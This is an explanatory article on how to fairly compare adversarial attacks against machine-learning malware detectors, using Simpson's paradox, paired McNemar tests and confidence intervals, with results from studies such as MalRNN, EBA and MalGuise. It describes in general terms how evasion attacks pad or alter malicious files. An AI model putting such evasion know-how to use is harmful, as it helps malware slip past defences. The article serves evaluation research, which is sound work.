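A comparison of two attacks can mislead if researchers test them on different files, even with the same detector, threshold and budget. Some malware is much easier to disguise than other malware, and an attack tested mostly on easy files will look strong.

### A better attack with a lower score

Suppose that attack X gets 90% of easy files and 30% of hard files past a detector, while attack Y gets 85% and 25% past it. One team tests X on 200 easy and 800 hard files. Another team tests Y on 800 easy and 200 hard files.

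| Attack | Easy files that evade | Hard files that evade | All files that evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 180 of 200 (90%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |
| Y | 680 of 800 (85%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 730 of 1,000 (73%) |

Y's overall success rate is 31 points higher, although X is better on both kinds of file. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If both teams had used the same mix of files, X would have led by 5 points, whatever the mix.

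A much smaller difference between the test sets is enough to hide X's lead. If *e* is the share of easy files in a test set, X succeeds on 30 + 60*e* per cent of files and Y on 25 + 60*e* per cent. Y therefore scores higher than X when the share of easy files is more than 8.3 percentage points higher in Y's test set than in X's. For example, X scores 60% on a set with 50% easy files, and Y scores 61% on a set with 60%.

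Switching to another measure doesn't correct the ranking. If the detector caught all of the malware before the attacks, it still catches 580 files under X and 270 under Y. With the same benign files in both tests, Y would look like the stronger attack on accuracy, recall, precision and F1.

A researcher who knows which files are easy can correct for this by giving each group the same weight for both attacks. With equal weights, X scores 60% and Y scores 55%. But this corrects only for differences the researcher knows about.

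### What makes a file hard to disguise

A high starting score makes a file harder to get past a detector, because the attack has to lower the score further to reach the threshold. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the files that EMBER scored highest were harder to get past it, and their scores also fell less than those of other files.

Files with scores near 1 can differ greatly in difficulty. EMBER adds up the outputs of its decision trees and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat near 1, so large differences in the sum become small differences in the score. To evade detection at the study's threshold of 0.871, a file that scores 0.999 needs its sum to fall nearly twice as far as a file that scores 0.99.

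A file's size also affects how hard it is to attack. MalConv reads only the first 2 MB of a file, so padding added to the end of a larger file can't change its verdict. Some studies limit padding to a percentage of the file's size, which lets attacks add more bytes to larger files.

A file's format determines where an attack can change it. The PartialDOS attack that Kozák and Jureček tested alters only part of a short header at the start of a Windows program. MalGuise alters the places where a program calls a function, so it has few places to change in a program with few calls.

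Some files may be impossible to disguise. *Phantomware* (2026), which proposes a way to train detectors without generating evasive files, considers all the altered versions of a malicious file that still behave like the original. If the detector flags them all, no attack can succeed, whatever its budget. The argument shows that such files can exist, but not how common they are.

### Results by malware type

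*Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) reports success rates for eight types of malware. Its attack, MalRNN, uses a neural network trained on benign programs to generate bytes and adds them to the end of a malicious file. The table compares MalRNN with ordinary benign padding and with EBA, which chooses padding based on the detector's score. ConvNet is another neural network that reads raw bytes.

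| Malware type | Files | Benign padding on MalConv | Benign padding on ConvNet | EBA on MalConv | MalRNN on MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adware | 1,947 | 49.2% | 33.2% | 75.6% | 68.8% |
| Backdoor | 678 | 41.3% | 27.4% | 68.3% | 72.7% |
| Botnet | 526 | 20.3% | 66.2% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| Dropper | 904 | 41.9% | 35.6% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| Ransomware | 900 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% |
| Rootkit | 53 | 11.3% | 35.9% | 56.6% | 69.2% |
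| Spyware | 640 | 35.3% | 47.0% | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| Virus | 659 | 28.2% | 49.9% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| All | 6,307 | 39.4% | 36.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |

MalRNN has the higher overall rate on MalConv, but EBA does better on adware and ransomware, which make up 45% of the files. If these two types made up more than about 60%, and the rates for each type stayed the same, EBA would rank first. Unlike in the example with X and Y, neither attack is better on every type, so the right ranking depends on which malware the reader cares about.

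No type of malware is hard to get past every detector with every attack. With benign padding, botnet programs, which let an attacker control many infected computers, were the second-hardest type to get past MalConv but the easiest to get past ConvNet.

When MalRNN had to evade three detectors at once, it did worst on botnets (23.6%) and ransomware (29.3%) and best on backdoors (54.3%). The researchers suggest that ransomware is hard because its encryption code stands out, and that backdoors are easier because they often sit inside benign programs. They did not test these explanations, and EBA's best result on MalConv was on ransomware.

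Another problem with comparing EBA and MalRNN is that the researchers may have tested MalRNN on far fewer files, in which case its lead could come from the choice of files. EBA's rates on MalConv all correspond to whole numbers of files, such as 30 of the 53 rootkits, but MalRNN's rates for six of the eight types don't. Its 69.23% for rootkits would mean 36.7 files out of 53, whereas 9 out of 13 gives that percentage, and 6 out of 7 gives its 85.71% for viruses.

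The 2026 dataset organised by family and type is much larger, but the paper gives no success rates for individual families or types. The dataset was built by running five attack tools in six configurations and keeping the best altered version of each file. No configuration succeeded on 7.8% of the malware that EMBER had caught in the collection labelled by type, compared with 1.7% in the collection labelled by family. Because the two collections come from different sources, this gap shows that results can vary between collections, but it doesn't show which kinds of malware are hard to attack.

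### Predicting whether an attack will work

In *Crystal Ball*, Berger, Hajaj and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which attacks would work on which Android apps. They built several attacks on real apps, and these attacks lowered the detection rates of well-known detectors by up to 97%. For 98% of the apps submitted to VirusTotal, fewer scanners flagged the altered version than the original. The attacks did not all work equally well, so the researchers trained a separate classifier for each one to predict whether it would succeed.

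Berger and colleagues report high success rates for these classifiers, which suggests that difficulty depends on recognisable properties of a file and not just on luck. However, if an attack works on 97% of apps, a program that always predicted success would be right 97% of the time, so the classifiers need to be compared with that simple guess.

Good predictions would also let an attacker choose the most promising attack for each file, which would make an overall ranking less important. An attack that ranks second overall would still be useful if it worked on files where the top-ranked attack fails.

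### Malware that is newer than the training data

Malware changes over time, so a detector gradually goes out of date. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines whether this also makes attacks more successful. Using Android apps from 2008 to 2020, the researchers trained detectors on one year's apps and tested them on apps from later years. They altered the apps' features with FGSM, using a substitute model, but did not build working apps from the altered features.

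Accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the type of features and whether the apps had run on real phones or in an emulator. A correlation of 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger loss.

Ageing alone can cause most of this loss. Detectors that used counts of system calls from apps run in an emulator were 18 points less accurate under attack than in the training year. But the attack made only 0.3% of their correct classifications wrong, so it can't explain the loss.

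FGSM was more effective against detectors that used permissions and similar features, overturning 22% of correct verdicts on the emulator data and 18% on the real-phone data. Even against these detectors, the median ratio of the success rate in later years to the rate in the training year was about 1, so success did not typically increase in later years, though it did for some detectors trained on the earliest apps. These rates also include benign apps, so they don't show how much more malware evaded detection.

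Results can also vary considerably over shorter periods. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested MalGuise on Windows malware from five successive months in 2024. Against an undefended detector, the attack's average success rate was 12.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points between months. In each month of the dataset after the first, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month. The researchers retrained the detector every month, so the new files may not explain all the variation. Still, comparing one attack tested in August with another tested in December would be unreliable.

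### How test sets come to differ

Researchers may start with the same files for every attack and still end up comparing different ones. The detector had already misclassified most of the files that Kozák and Jureček discarded, and those misclassified files should be the same for every attack on that detector. But they had 2,035 altered malicious files left for FullDOS and 5,511 for ExtendDOS, although both attacks targeted MalConv. Something other than misclassification must have removed thousands of files from the FullDOS results.

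Differences of this size could change the ranking of PartialDOS and MAB-Malware. PartialDOS evaded MalConv with 93.05% of 3,065 files, and MAB-Malware with 90.99% of 5,397. If the larger set includes all the files in the smaller one, and MAB-Malware succeeded on fewer than about 88% of the additional files, then it did better than PartialDOS on the files they shared.

Software failures can also remove files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes attack tools that froze while processing malware. The researchers divided the files into thousands of small batches and restarted a frozen batch once. If it froze again, they discarded the whole batch, typically 10 to 20 files. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, but in a comparison of attacks it would favour a tool that freezes on complicated files, if those files are also hard to disguise.

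One of the tools, Pesidious, sometimes returned the same altered program for many different inputs. This happened 2,143 times in the collection labelled by type. The researchers removed these copies from the final dataset because counting each as a separate success would have given one program far too much weight.

Size limits are another cause. The study rejected altered files above 25 MB, and one tool produced some files larger than 1 GB. When an attack greatly enlarges files, those that were already large are more likely to exceed the limit. If the researcher excludes these files instead of counting them as failures, the attack's success rate is measured mostly on small files.

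If a test counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack, the test set depends on the detector. EMBER caught 42.1% of the original files in the collection labelled by family, while the newer EMBER2024 model caught 97.6%. An attack on EMBER would therefore be tested on about 18,800 files, and the same attack on EMBER2024 on about 43,500.

The mix of families can change as well. In an experiment in *Phantomware*, MalConv had only five training examples from the family being tested. It caught all ten newer files for 34 of the 57 families but missed one to nine for each of the others. A success rate calculated only on detected malware would give little weight to the families MalConv often missed.

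### Using only malware that every detector catches

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* compares nine versions of a detector, eight of them trained to resist attacks. Each version has its own threshold and catches different malware. To make the attack success rates comparable, the researchers attacked only the files that all nine versions caught beforehand. They call these files the common malware set.

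This gives every version the same files, but it leaves out any malware that at least one version misses. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining files are the ones the detectors recognise most confidently. Such files are probably harder to disguise than average, so the attacks would probably succeed more often on malware in general.

A single weak detector can determine which files remain in the common set. One version caught an average of 31.3% of unaltered malware, compared with 70.3% for the undefended version. At the strictest false positive limit, the common set for September 2024 contained 54 files, although the dataset has 1,337 malicious files from that month.

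Results on the common set also don't show how much malware each version misses. MalGuise had its lowest success rate, 3.2%, against the version that caught 31.3% of malware. Its success rate was 5.1% against another version, which caught 70.0%. If these success rates held for all the malware that each version caught, recall under attack would be about 0.30 for the first and 0.66 for the second. The version that looks most resistant would therefore miss far more malware than the other. Reporting recall over all malware alongside the common-set results would show this difference.

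A researcher who compares attacks on one detector doesn't need such a common set, because the detector catches the same original files before every attack. They only need to run every attack on all those files and count a crash, an unchanged file or an oversized file as a failure. If a crash comes from a bug that an attacker could easily fix, it's worth also reporting results that leave out the affected files for every attack.

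### Comparing attacks file by file

Testing attacks on the same files also lets researchers see where the results differ. Suppose they run attacks X and Y on 100 malicious files that a detector catches.

| | Y evades | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| X evades | 45 | 15 |
| X fails | 5 | 35 |

X succeeds on 60 files and Y on 50. The attacks either both succeed or both fail on 80 files, so those files don't show which is stronger. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the other 20, of which X alone succeeds on 15 and Y alone on 5. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeds, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4.1% of the time (p = 0.041), so this is moderate evidence that X is stronger.

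A common approximation is to square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum. This gives (15 − 5)² / 20 = 5, or p = 0.025 under a chi-squared distribution. The coin-toss calculation is more reliable when the attacks differ on so few files.

This test requires more than the success rates. X could also succeed on 60 files and Y on 50 if 30 files evaded detection only under X and 20 only under Y. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time, so the same 10-point lead would be weak evidence that X is better. Researchers should therefore publish either the result for every file or, for each attack, the number of files on which only that attack succeeded.

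The table also shows that at least one of the two attacks works on 65 of the 100 files, so an attacker who used both could succeed on five more files than with X alone.

A small difference can have a low p-value. With 10,000 files, a split of 1,100 to 1,000 gives p = 0.03, but the lead is only one percentage point. The size of the lead therefore needs its own confidence interval. In the first example, the 95% interval for X's lead runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

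### How uncertain a success rate is

A success rate from a small test is uncertain even if the researchers chose the files at random. For a rate *p* measured on *n* files, an approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Number of files | 95% interval for a measured rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 54 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many files. The smallest common set has only 54 files, so one file changes the success rate by 1.9 points. The average success rates of the two versions above, 5.1% and 3.2%, also differ by 1.9 points, although those averages cover many more files.

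The formula doesn't work well for rates near 0% or 100%. If none of 100 files evades detection, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the attack could never succeed. But an attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail on all 100 files about 5% of the time.

Overlapping intervals also don't show that two attacks are equally strong. In the first example, X's interval is about 50% to 70% and Y's is about 40% to 60%, yet McNemar's test shows a difference. The separate intervals don't account for the fact that both attacks were tested on the same files.

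Both the intervals and McNemar's test assume that each file provides independent evidence. Malware from one family often shares much of its code, so an attack that works on one member will probably work on many others. If all 15 files that favour X came from one family, they might reflect a single weakness in the detector. A researcher can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, instead of individual files, and recalculating X's lead each time. If the lead often disappears, the test set contains too few families to rank the two attacks.
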